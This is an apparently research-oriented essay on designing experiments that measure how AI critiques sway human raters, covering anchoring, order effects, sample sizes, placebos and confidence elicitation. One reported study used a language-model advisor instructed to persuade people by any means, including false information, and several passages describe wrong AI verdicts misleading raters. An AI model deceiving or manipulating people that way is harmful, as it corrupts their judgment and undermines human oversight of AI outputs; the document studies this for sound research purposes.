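The figure of about 45% follows from the other numbers in its row and the assistant's own accuracy. (A figure caption in the paper puts unassisted accuracy at 69.3%, but the two unassisted figures in the table average out at 67.4%, so 67.3% looks right.)

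Showing people the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised their overall accuracy by 2.5 points, too little to rule out chance. Accuracy rose by about 15 points when the assistant was right and fell by about 16 when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score made little difference. People who saw a verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning were also less accurate when the assistant was wrong, but the drop was smaller. The remaining three groups saw either a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict. Their accuracy rose when the assistant was right, and the drop when it was wrong was too small to rule out chance.

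Both columns on the right are best compared with the unassisted group, because the sentences the assistant got wrong were harder for everybody. Unassisted raters were 10 points less accurate on those sentences than on the ones it got right, so the 15-point drop among raters who saw the evidence doesn't by itself show that the assistant misled them. Even when the assistant was wrong, raters who saw the evidence were 2.5 points more accurate than unassisted raters, although that difference could be chance.

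The best kind of help depends on how often the assistant is right. If the two effects stayed constant, showing reasoning and verdicts would do more harm than good if the assistant were right less than about 53% of the time, and would work better than evidence alone if it were right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help worked better than evidence on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

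*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how much the mix of correct and incorrect advice can affect a result. The study compared four ways of presenting AI advice that was right 75% of the time. From the plainest presentation to the most detailed, the share of people who followed correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and the share who overrode wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People became more willing to follow advice but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. Assuming that people who overrode wrong advice always reached the right answer, accuracy rose by about five points. If the advice had been right only 25% of the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have fallen by about four points.

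Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance on an assistant. For Jain and colleagues, it means doing significantly worse than unassisted raters when the assistant is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses the term more loosely. One form of help raised accuracy by 17.4 points on 46 items that the AI had answered correctly, and by a statistically unclear 5.3 points on 76 items that it had got wrong. The researchers took this difference as a sign of overreliance. But the help did not make people less accurate on the second set, where unassisted accuracy was just 19.3%, and an assistant ought to help more on items it answers correctly.

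Jain and colleagues warn that they sorted sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was correct, not by whether each claim and piece of evidence was. A wrong verdict can come with accurate quotations. If a sentence makes two claims and the assistant is right about one, a rater might learn something useful from an output that counts as wrong. This matters most for the groups who weren't shown the verdict. Their results under "assistant wrong" don't measure a false-alarm rate, because they never saw the wrong verdict.

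Evidence alone was the only form of help that produced a statistically significant gain in overall accuracy (p = 0.023). But nine groups were compared against the same baseline, so one such result could easily occur by chance. A simple correction for nine comparisons would require p below about 0.006. The harm from reasoning and verdicts meets that threshold (p < 0.001), but the benefit of evidence doesn't. In a later wave with more practised raters, evidence no longer helped. The harm from showing raters a persuasive wrong verdict is therefore better supported than the benefit of showing them evidence.

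### Raters who have seen critiques before

Keeping the ten groups separate guarded against carry-over from one form of help to another. Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues had seen signs of such carry-over in 2023, as they report in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2024). They recruited raters with relevant education to score AI answers to questions about climate change on eight dimensions, including accuracy, completeness and tone. GPT-4 wrote a critique for each dimension and, where facts were at issue, was given Wikipedia passages to quote.

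Bulian and colleagues counted the problems that raters reported in GPT-4's answers under three conditions. Raters who had never seen AI critiques reported the fewest problems, and raters who had critiques in front of them reported the most. Raters who had no critiques this time but had seen them in earlier studies, always on other examples, fell in between. The researchers conclude that raters learn from repeated exposure to critiques. That is plausible, but nothing indicates that they chose at random which raters had seen critiques before, and raters who return for several studies may simply be more diligent.

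Some of the extra problems that raters report after seeing critiques may not be real. In a separate check on 30 examples, each written to contain a known problem, the majority of three raters caught the problem in 23 examples (77%) with critiques and 18 (60%) without. Since every example had a problem, the check could not measure how often critiques lead raters to see one that isn't there. Bulian and colleagues warn that a model may convince raters of false issues. Raters who found the critiques unhelpful gave higher scores, which reassured Bulian and colleagues that raters were thinking critically. But a rater who liked the answer anyway would also call its critique unhelpful.

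Carry-over of this kind makes a critique look less effective. Suppose raters report 2.0 problems per answer if they have never seen critiques, 2.6 if they saw them last month and 3.2 with critiques on the screen. The measured effect is 1.2 problems if the control group is newcomers, but 0.6 if it is raters who saw critiques last month. The smaller number is the right one for a manager deciding whether to keep showing critiques to raters who already know them, but it understates the total effect critiques have had on those raters.

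Keeping groups separate reduces precision, because differences in how harshly people rate no longer cancel out within each comparison. Alternatively, every rater can do one block of items with critiques and one without, in random order. Liu and Zhang point out that the first block is still a valid between-subject experiment, so researchers lose nothing by collecting the second. They reanalyzed 453 people's views on public spending, which was described as either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". The standard error was 0.070 using first answers only and 0.033 using both, while the estimates barely differed (−0.289 and −0.278).

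Carry-over is unlikely to be equal in both orders, however, because only raters who start with critiques learn what to look for before the second block. The experimenter should therefore commit beforehand to using the first block for the main estimate, regardless of the result of any later test for carry-over.

### How many raters each arm needs

Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 100, scores have a standard deviation of 25, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. If each rater scores one item, the number needed in each arm is

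n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² ≈ 392

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the effect to 2.5 points would quadruple the required sample size.

A pre-rating reduces this number even when the experimenter is only interested in the difference between arms. Much of the spread in final scores comes from lasting differences between raters, which the pre-rating also measures. Using the pre-rating as a covariate removes the part of each final score that it predicts. If the pre-rating and final score have a correlation of 0.7, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of the original, and the requirement falls to about 200 per arm. Subtracting the pre-rating from the final score instead requires about 235 per arm.

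The saving is smaller than it looks, because two arms of 200 raters who each rate twice supply 800 ratings, about as many as the 784 from two arms of 392 who rate once. If a pre-rating doubled the cost of each rater, the budget would buy about the same precision either way. In annotation the cost usually rises by less than that, because a rater who has already read both answers can score them again quickly. Diaz and Rossiter, in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, point out more generally that a more precise design may force researchers to use a smaller sample. They found that only 32 of 217 recent political science experiments had asked the outcome question beforehand or grouped similar people before assigning them to arms.

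Raters' wish to look consistent also offsets part of the reduction in sample size. In the survey experiments of Jordan and colleagues, asking the question beforehand shrank effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). A 5-point effect would become 4 points, and the required sample would rise from 200 to about 313 per arm. That is still below 392, but the experiment would underestimate the original effect.

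Splitting results by critique quality can require far more raters. If sound and unsound critiques argue for the same side of the same pairs, the experimenter can compare those two arms directly, and 392 raters in each are again enough to detect a 5-point difference. Jain and colleagues couldn't do this, because the assistant was right about some sentences and wrong about others. Each set of sentences then needs its own control group, and the experimenter has to compare the critique's effect in one set with its effect in the other. With one score per rater, detecting a 5-point difference between those effects requires about 785 raters in each of the four groups, or 3,140 in all.

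### The Solomon four-group design

Whether to ask for a pre-rating is itself something an experimenter can randomise. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design for this in 1949. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* describes it as a two-by-two layout, with the treatment on one side and the earlier measurement on the other. Here is how it might look for the weather-station program, with invented mean scores from 0 (B much better) to 100 (A much better):

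| Group | Pre-rating | Critique of A | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Yes | 56 |
| 2 | 62 | No | 61 |
| 3 | Not asked | Yes | 52 |
| 4 | Not asked | No | 62 |

Groups 3 and 4 form an ordinary post-only experiment, in which the critique lowers the score by 10 points. Between groups 1 and 2, it lowers the score by only 5 points. The 5-point difference between these effects measures how much committing to a rating first reduces the critique's effect, which here is by half. The difference between groups 2 and 4, here 1 point, is the effect of an earlier rating on a later one when there is no critique. Group 2 also serves as a re-rating control.

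The Solomon design is used to measure the gap between the critique's effect with a pre-rating and its effect without one, but this gap is also the hardest number to estimate. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 785 raters per group. If the pre-rating weakened a 5-point effect by 20%, as in the survey experiments, the gap would be only 1 point, and detecting it would take nearly 20,000 raters per group. An annotation team can realistically use the design to find out whether pre-ratings cut the effect in half, but not whether they reduce it by a fifth.

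*Solomon's four group design*, a statistics note from the MRC CBU, a British brain-research unit, outlines a common analysis that first tests for this gap. If the test finds none, the analyst then examines the critique's overall effect across all four groups. This test can easily miss a gap that matters, as a test for carry-over can, so reporting both effects with their confidence intervals is safer.

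A gap of zero doesn't prove that the pre-rating didn't change anyone's response, either. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) makes this point about any question asked before a treatment, such as how far a rater trusts AI. The question may push some people's answers up and others' down, and if those shifts cancel exactly, the averages will still match.

Pre-ratings may weaken effects because people who remember their first answer try to stick to it. Jordan and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked people whether their views had changed during the survey. Among those who described their own change correctly, asking for a pre-rating shrank effects by 54%, compared with 2% among everyone else. Jordan and colleagues treat this evidence cautiously because they asked about change after the treatment, which itself affected who answered correctly.

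### What the control group should read

A critique can affect ratings in ways other than through its argument. Raters who see one spend longer on the task, read about the answers a second time and may infer that somebody thinks there's a problem. If the control group sees only a blank space, the experiment measures the combined effect of all this and the argument. That combined effect is what a manager needs to know when deciding whether to add critiques to the tool. To isolate the effect of the argument, the control group needs a placebo, which is a neutral text of the same length.

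For the critique about the empty list, the placebo could read, "Both answers define a function that takes a list of readings. Each goes through the list one reading at a time and keeps the largest one found so far." This is almost the same length as the critique and also sends the rater back to the code. But it might make a careful reader wonder what happens if there are no readings, which would give the placebo some of the critique's effect. An unrelated text, such as a history of weather stations, avoids that problem, but raters will soon stop reading it. Three arms (critique, placebo and blank space) are better than two, because comparing the placebo with the blank space measures the effect of extra text, while comparing the critique with the placebo isolates what the argument adds.

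Jain and colleagues had no placebo, but two of their groups suggest what one might have shown. Raters who saw only search results took the longest over each sentence and were barely more accurate than those with no help, so extra reading time does not by itself make raters more accurate. The debate group saw about twice as much text as the group with the next most, and was the least accurate of the ten. Jain and colleagues suspect that many of these raters gave up reading. If so, the result reflects the debate's length as well as its form, and a fair test would have given another group an equally long text arguing one side.

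In the study by Palta and colleagues, the length of an argument had almost no relation to how far ratings moved. This is mildly reassuring for experimenters who can't match lengths exactly, but they still need a placebo because the comparison included only arguments.

### Counting raters and items correctly

Each group in the fact-checking experiment produced roughly 2,600 ratings, about 36 per rater. The design effect measures how much information is lost because each person gives several ratings. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of ratings per rater and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. Even if ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 35 × 0.05 = 2.75, so the 2,600 ratings carry about as much information as 940 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation would make confidence intervals about 40% too narrow.

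Ratings also cluster by item, because some critiques work on almost everyone and others on hardly anyone. The result therefore depends on which critiques the experimenter wrote. Palta and colleagues found that arguments in favour changed the distribution of CommonsenseQA ratings (p = 0.001), but their test treats 500 ratings of 100 answers as 500 independent observations. Jain and colleagues' models of the ten groups allowed for differences between raters but not between sentences. All the groups worked from the same set of sentences, so a few very hard ones can't explain the differences between groups, but they still limit how confidently anyone can extend the results to new sentences.

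The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression in which each rater and each item has its own baseline and each item can also have its own critique effect. However, no model can make up for having too few items. Suppose the true effect of a critique varies across items with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 items, the standard error of the average effect is at least 15 / √20 ≈ 3.4 points, however many raters take part, so an average effect of 5 points could not be distinguished from zero. Detecting it with 80% probability would take at least 71 items, each with its own critique.

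## Order and timing of critiques

The effect of a critique can depend on its order and timing. Raters may read it before they form a view or after they commit to one, and before or after an opposing critique. They may give their final rating within seconds or after several days. Earlier critiques may also have affected how much they trust the critic. An experimenter has to vary each of these factors separately, because any of them could cause a low rate of change.

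### The first rating as an anchor

People who start from a number and adjust it tend to adjust too little, a bias that psychologists call anchoring. For a rater, that number can be their own first rating. A small change after a critique may be due to anchoring, or the critique may have justified only a small change. To tell which, the experimenter needs to know what rating people would have given if they had seen the same information without rating first.

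Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment based on this comparison in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*. Authors often complain that conference reviewers barely change their scores after reading a reply, and anchoring was a plausible explanation. The experimenters recruited 108 researchers who had a PhD in computing or were working towards one, and asked each to review the same invented paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops.

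The paper's main result appeared in an animated chart. Half the reviewers saw the chart work properly, showing the tool's evaluation score rise from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw a chart frozen on its first frame, where the score reached only 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews. The reviewers believed the study was about animations in scientific papers.

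| Mean score | Overall (1–10) | Evaluation (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen chart, first score | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| Same reviewers after the correction | 5.91 | 2.39 |
| Reviewers who saw only the working chart | 6.04 | 2.35 |

If reviewers anchor, the scores in the second row should stay below those in the third. Liu and colleagues measured this with A, the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer from the working-chart group gave a higher score than a randomly chosen one from the corrected group, with ties split evenly. A value of 0.5 means no difference. They found A = 0.50 for the overall score and 0.49 for the evaluation score (p = 0.61 for both), so neither score showed significant anchoring.

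This comparison isolates anchoring because both groups had the same paper in front of them after the correction. The correction was identical for everyone, and because it was a plain fact, nobody could reasonably dismiss it as a weak argument. The web page was at fault, so reviewers had no reason to mark the authors down for a mistake. The cover story also kept reviewers from trying to look open-minded. In the four-group design for the weather-station program, the equivalent comparison is between the final ratings of groups 1 and 3. Both groups read the critique, but only group 1 rated beforehand.

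The trial also suggests that a low rate of change isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. Of the 54 reviewers who saw the frozen chart, 39 left their overall score unchanged, but the average score still rose by 0.39. That is most of the difference the correction could be expected to make, since reviewers who saw the right chart from the start scored only about half a point higher.

### What 108 reviewers could have missed

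The absence of a significant difference is weak evidence here, at least for the overall score. The scores in the corrected group had a variance of 2.53 and those in the working-chart group 2.00. With 54 people in each group and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the difference that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was about

(1.64 + 0.84) × √(2.53/54 + 2.00/54) ≈ 0.72 points

Even if reviewers had ignored the correction altogether, they would have finished only 0.52 points below the other group, so the trial had little better than an even chance of detecting complete anchoring. Liu and colleagues had planned to detect a difference of 0.25 points and report that their scores varied more than they had expected. The extra variance explains only part of why the trial missed that target. With the average variance in the conference data they used for planning (1.53), the detectable difference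 would still have been about 0.6.

The evaluation score, which the chart affected most, is more informative. A was 0.64 before the correction and 0.49 afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.59). Complete anchoring would have left it near 0.64, so these reviewers did respond to the correction, though they may not have adjusted fully. For the overall score, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.61, which includes the value before any revisions, 0.59.

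Anchoring may depend on confidence. Among the 13 reviewers in each group who were least confident in their judgment, A was 0.63, but the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.83. Preference raters may also anchor more than these reviewers did, because nobody had told the reviewers, or the survey respondents who answered twice, that they had judged badly.

### Seeing advice first or second

Experiments on AI advice more often compare two workflows. In one, people see the advice together with the case. In the other, they record a provisional answer before seeing the advice and may then revise it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool flagged the findings it classified as present.

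The 11 radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start agreed with 71% of them, and the 8 who gave a provisional answer before seeing them agreed with 65%. The difference passed the study's lenient 10% significance threshold (p = 0.07). The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Asking for a provisional answer added no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image.

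Answering before seeing the AI's advice made people less willing to follow it, whether or not it was right. On the findings where radiologists seldom disagree, those who saw the AI's flags immediately were 96% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If those differences are real, showing the advice immediately gives higher accuracy overall once the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. That threshold is very rough because there were so few radiologists.

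People who see the advice first may anchor on it, and people who answer first may anchor on their own answer, so neither group is a neutral baseline. A 6-point gap between them could come from either effect. Liu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity because their correction was always true, which made the reviewers who had it from the start a fair baseline for the others.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, offer a different explanation for the benefit of answering first. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two designs, people saw the AI's suggestion at once. Three others slowed people down by making them decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

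When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the immediate designs and 48% in the slower ones. The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another. One of them made people wait 30 seconds without committing to an answer, so the improvement may come from having time to think. To attribute the improvement to the first rating itself, an experimenter needs a comparison group that spends the same time with the answers but doesn't record a first rating.

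Accuracy over all the meals was about the same with the slower designs (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that the slower designs lowered accuracy on meals with correct suggestions from about 72% to 67%. Like the radiologists, people became more resistant to both good and bad advice.

Other results differ. Fogliato and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Green and Chen found marginal gains from asking for a prediction first, while a similar one by Fogliato and others in 2021 detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of pathologists, found that the experts moved on average slightly less than halfway from their own first estimate to the AI's figure. This seems hard to reconcile with radiologists who revised 5% of their disagreements. The scale may explain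 part of the difference, since a pathologist can shift an estimate from 40% to 50% but a radiologist has to call a finding present or absent. A five-point preference scale would probably show changes that a forced choice between A and B would miss.

The largest contrast comes from *Beyond AI advice*, which pools ten datasets. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas a second person, who judged the same case without seeing the advice, gave the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. Commitment to a first answer probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Everyone in the first group had already got the case wrong, and many would presumably have got it wrong again with no memory of their first answer, while the second group included people who would have been right all along. Commitment was an advantage when the AI was wrong, as 80% of those who disagreed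 kept their correct answer, while only 47% of the independent second judges answered differently from the AI.

### Two opposing critiques

Raters often have to weigh a critique of each answer. Suppose one critique says that Answer A crashes on an empty list, and another says that Answer B gives a beginner hardly any explanation. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992, the belief-adjustment model, that predicts when the order will matter. In the notation of *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), each new piece of evidence changes a belief as follows:

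C_k = C_(k−1) + w_k × [s(e_k) − R]

C_(k−1) is the strength of the belief, from 0 to 1, before the kth piece of evidence, and C_k is its strength afterwards. The term s(e_k) is how strong the evidence seems on its own, and R is a reference point. When people evaluate a single claim, such as "A is the better answer", R is 0 and s runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). The weight w_k equals C_(k−1) for evidence against the claim and 1 − C_(k−1) for evidence in favour.

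These weights produce what Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe as a contrast or surprise effect: the more firmly someone believes a claim, the more a negative item hurts it and the less a positive one helps. Take a rater whose belief that A is better starts at 0.60, and give both critiques a strength of 0.5:

| Order | Start | After first critique | After second critique |
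|---|---|---|---|
| Critique of A, then of B | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65 |
| Critique of B, then of A | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 |

The rater reads the same two texts in both rows but picks A in one and B in the other. The later critique has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. In a primacy effect, earlier evidence counts for more. The gap in final belief between the two orders is always the product of the two strengths, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whatever the rater's initial belief. Two critiques of the same answer produce no gap, because each multiplies the rater's belief in that answer by a fixed fraction and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

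The order of independent critiques would not affect the final belief of a rater who followed the rules of probability. For example, a belief of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. If one critique halves the odds and the other doubles them, the odds end at 1.5 to 1 in either order.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that support the model. Recency appeared when the pieces of evidence conflicted and grew when they differed more in strength and direction, as the product rule implies. It persisted even after participants were trained, so telling raters to weigh both critiques equally is unlikely to eliminate the effect.

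Recency could also arise because people give too little weight to their earlier beliefs each time they receive new information, as proposed in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*. Under the belief-adjustment model, the order of a strong and a weak critique of the same answer doesn't matter, but if raters underweight their earlier beliefs, the strong critique lowers the rating more when it comes last. An annotation team could test the two explanations with critiques it already has.

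The calculation above assumes that the rater updates after each critique. A rater who reads both critiques before rating can weigh them against each other, and two equal and opposite critiques should then cancel out. Although order may still matter, this is a good reason to ask for one rating at the end unless the study needs to measure the change after each critique.

Text can also have more influence when it comes first. In *First Impressions* (2026), people rated products after seeing an AI-written summary and a set of user reviews. The summary influenced ratings more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. A summary may shape how people read what follows. If critiques work the same way, a general verdict on an answer could change ratings more when it comes first, and a specific objection could change them more when it comes last.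 Experimenters can safely assume only that order might matter, so they should randomise it and report the results for each order.

### The last word in a debate

In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before answering it and also has the final turn. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured how much this order helps the second speaker in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. Four language models, matched in every pairing, debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, over three rounds. The second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in every pairing except OpenAI's o3 against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

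The judge was also a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so this result doesn't establish how large the advantage would be with human raters. The judge also had strong leanings, choosing the same side of a question in about 86% of its sequential debates on average, regardless of the debaters. The questions had no correct answers, so there is no way to tell whether the second speakers moved the judge towards better or worse verdicts.

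The design also gives the second speaker an advantage in information, because a reply can target the weakest point in the argument before it, and an advantage in position, because the judge reads the reply last. An experimenter can separate the two by having both critiques written in advance, with neither writer seeing the other's text, and showing them in both orders. Any remaining advantage for the later text must come from position. Real replies can't be reordered this way, because a rebuttal that begins "the function does not start from zero" makes no sense before the claim it rebuts. For the same reason, the researchers could swap the arguments only in their simultaneous debates, where both speakers wrote each round without seeing the other's new argument.

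### The delay before the final rating

There is much less evidence on how long the effect of a critique lasts. Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, studied 80 children aged six and nine, some of whom gave a judgment after every piece of information. The latest piece had a strong but brief effect, while the children also formed more stable beliefs based on all the information. If adult raters behave similarly, the gap between the two orders in the weather example should shrink when the final rating comes later, but this is a guess because the study's setting was very different from rating AI outputs.

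A study can vary two delays. A longer gap between the first rating and the critique gives raters time to forget their first answer, which should weaken it as an anchor. A longer gap between the critique and the final rating gives them time to forget the critique. The second gap matters more to an annotation team that wants raters to learn something lasting from a critique.

Longer delays also increase the ordinary drift in ratings, so every delay needs its own re-rating control. Here are some invented switching rates:

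| Final rating | With critique | Re-rating control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 35% | 12% | 23 points |
| The next day | 30% | 18% | 12 points |

The part of the rate due to the critique nearly halves overnight, even though the raw rate hardly falls. Using the immediate control for both rows would have hidden most of that drop, putting the next-day effect at 18 points. The experimenter should also assign raters to a delay at random, because those who choose to come back the next day may be more conscientious, and conscientious raters may respond differently to critiques.

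### What earlier critiques teach

A rater who has read many critiques from the same source may learn how much to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. People answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an advisor and answered those five again. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's original answer.

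The table gives the share of people who adopted the advisor's answer in that fifth conversation. "Revealed" means they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| | Always right before | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, revealed | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, not revealed | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, revealed | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, not revealed | 38% | – | 48% |
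| Experiment 4, revealed, AI advisor | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4, revealed, human advisor | 51% | 45% | – |

People learned to discount a bad advisor only when they saw the correct answers. Without those answers, an advisor that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The 48% in the third experiment is higher than the 38% beside it, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

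The 48% in the third experiment is more worrying than the 89% above it. In the first two experiments, people had been very unsure of their answer to the fifth question, and many would have changed it anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have done so in the first experiment. In the third, the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly and with the most confidence, and under 3% would have changed their answer anyway. Almost half of these people gave up a right answer, in which their confidence had averaged 95%, to an advisor that had never been right.

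Learning whom to trust did not always help. In the third experiment, the advisor argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation even if it had always been right before. Among people who had learned that its earlier answers were right, 67% accepted the false one, compared with 38% of those who had never learned the correct answers. Knowing the advisor's record had presumably made them less careful in judging its new argument.

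People responded to the content of the conversations. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when they did not learn the correct answers, they accepted 81% of the advisor's true claims that contradicted them and 48% of its false ones. When the advisor stated an answer without an argument, the figures were 25% and 32%. So the conversations helped people judge individual claims, but people did not infer from the false ones that the advisor was unreliable.

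Trust also seems to start high. In the second experiment it showed no trend over the five conversations, and in the first it fell as the advisor's errors became apparent. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students, and the advisor was instructed to persuade them by any means, including false information, so trust may develop differently with critics that try to be accurate.

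Preference raters seldom find out whether a critique was sound, so these results suggest that they will keep treating an unreliable critic much as they did at the start. Reading critiques may still affect raters in other ways. The climate raters who had seen critiques in earlier studies seemed to have learned what kinds of problem to look for, which they could do without knowing whether the critic was right. Trust in the critic and skill at finding errors can carry over separately, and an experimenter can largely prevent the first by withholding the correct verdicts until the study is over. After a training round with verified answers, by contrast, raters may begin the main task with a firm opinion of the critic.

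### Counterbalancing

The standard protection against order effects is counterbalancing, or giving different raters the same treatments in different orders. A Latin square does this with relatively few orders. It is a grid in which each treatment appears once in every row and column.

Suppose the experimenter has the weather-station program and three similar ones, and has prepared a sound critique, an unsound critique and a neutral placebo text for each. Raters can also see a program with no extra text. Four groups then cover all four positions:

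| Rater group | First program | Second program | Third program | Fourth program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Unsound | No text | Placebo |
| 2 | Unsound | Placebo | Sound | No text |
| 3 | Placebo | No text | Unsound | Sound |
| 4 | No text | Sound | Placebo | Unsound |

If raters get tired, the fatigue affects all four treatments equally, because each appears once in every position. Each treatment also comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. The sound critique follows the unsound one in group 3, the placebo in group 2 and the blank in group 4. A square that shifted the same sequence by one place in each row would lack this balance. The computer should shuffle the programs separately for each rater, so that the weather-station program isn't always first.

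Balance spreads carry-over across the treatments but doesn't eliminate it. Three of the four sound critiques in the square go to raters who have already seen another program, and two of those raters have already read an unsound critique. Adding more raters therefore doesn't remove the bias from unequal carry-over. The square also balances only the immediately preceding treatment, but a rater who caught a false claim in the first critique may remember it through the other three. Only the first column is free of carry-over, like the first block in a two-block design.

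Averaging over orders doesn't recover the judgment raters would have made if order had no effect, either. In the example with two opposing critiques, the rater ended at 0.65 or 0.40, depending on the order, for an average of 0.525. The critiques were equally strong, so a rater unaffected by order would have stayed at 0.60. Counterbalancing ensures that neither answer gains from always having its critique last, but a preference dataset stores individual labels, and each label still depends on the order its rater saw.

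Rearranging the rows also cannot remove the effect of the overall mix of sound and unsound critiques. Half the critiques in this square are unsound. If raters find out which ones, they will learn to expect the critic to be right half the time, and the false-alarm rate will describe raters with that expectation. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people gave way 61% of the time when none of the advice was correct and 95% of the time when all of it was. A team whose critic is usually right would need to test its raters with a similar proportion of sound critiques.

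## Asking for degrees of confidence and paying for truthful answers

A rater may be 90% confident that Answer A is better, then drop to 55% after reading a critique. The rater still picks A, so an experiment that records only the choice can't distinguish this rater from one who ignored the critique. Asking raters how confident they are before and after the critique reveals the change. The experimenter then has to work out how large a change the critique justified and give raters a reason to report their confidence honestly.

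### What each response format records

Suppose a rater judging the weather-station program is 80% sure that A is better, and 57% sure after the critique. Common formats would record this as follows:

| Format | Before | After | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of A or B | A | A | Every change that doesn't cross 50% |
| Choice with "cannot tell" | A | A or "cannot tell" | How sure this rater must be before choosing |
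| Five-point preference scale | A slightly better | A slightly better, or equal | Whether the rater became less sure or now sees a smaller difference |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | About 80 | About 57 | Exact values, because sliders are hard to place precisely |
| Typed probability | 80% | 57% | Little, if the rater is used to thinking in percentages |

The preference scale mixes the size of a difference with confidence in it. Answer B's check for an empty list is one extra line, so one rater may be certain that B is slightly better. Another may think B is probably much better without being sure. Both might choose "B slightly better", so researchers can't tell from a one-step move after a critique which part of the judgment changed.

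"Cannot tell" is ambiguous too, because one rater picks it when good arguments on both sides balance and another picks it when they have no opinion. The option is still worth offering, since a forced answer from someone with no opinion enters the dataset as a preference. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points out of 100.

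A probability carries the most information, and it lets an analyst plot a curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates. But "80% sure that A is better" has a definite meaning only if something, such as an expert panel's verdict, could settle the question. Raters who aren't paid for accuracy tend to give noisier answers and to fall back on 50%, as the economists Healy and Kagel point out in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. A rating of 50% after a counter-argument may therefore reflect either careful judgment or little effort.

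### How far a rater should move

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a benchmark. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that A is better divided by the probability that B is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a critique is the chance of seeing it if A is better, divided by the chance of seeing it if B is better. A rater who is 80% confident that A is better has odds of 4 to 1. If the critique is three times as likely when B is better, the ratio is 1/3, and the odds become 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 to 1, which is a probability of 1.33 / 2.33, or about 57%.

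So the rater's confidence in A should drop by 23 points, and the rater should still choose A. A critique of this strength justifies switching only for raters who started below 75% (odds of 3 to 1). If every rater starts at 80%, the ideal reversal rate is zero, and an experiment that counted only reversals would make perfect reasoners look stubborn.

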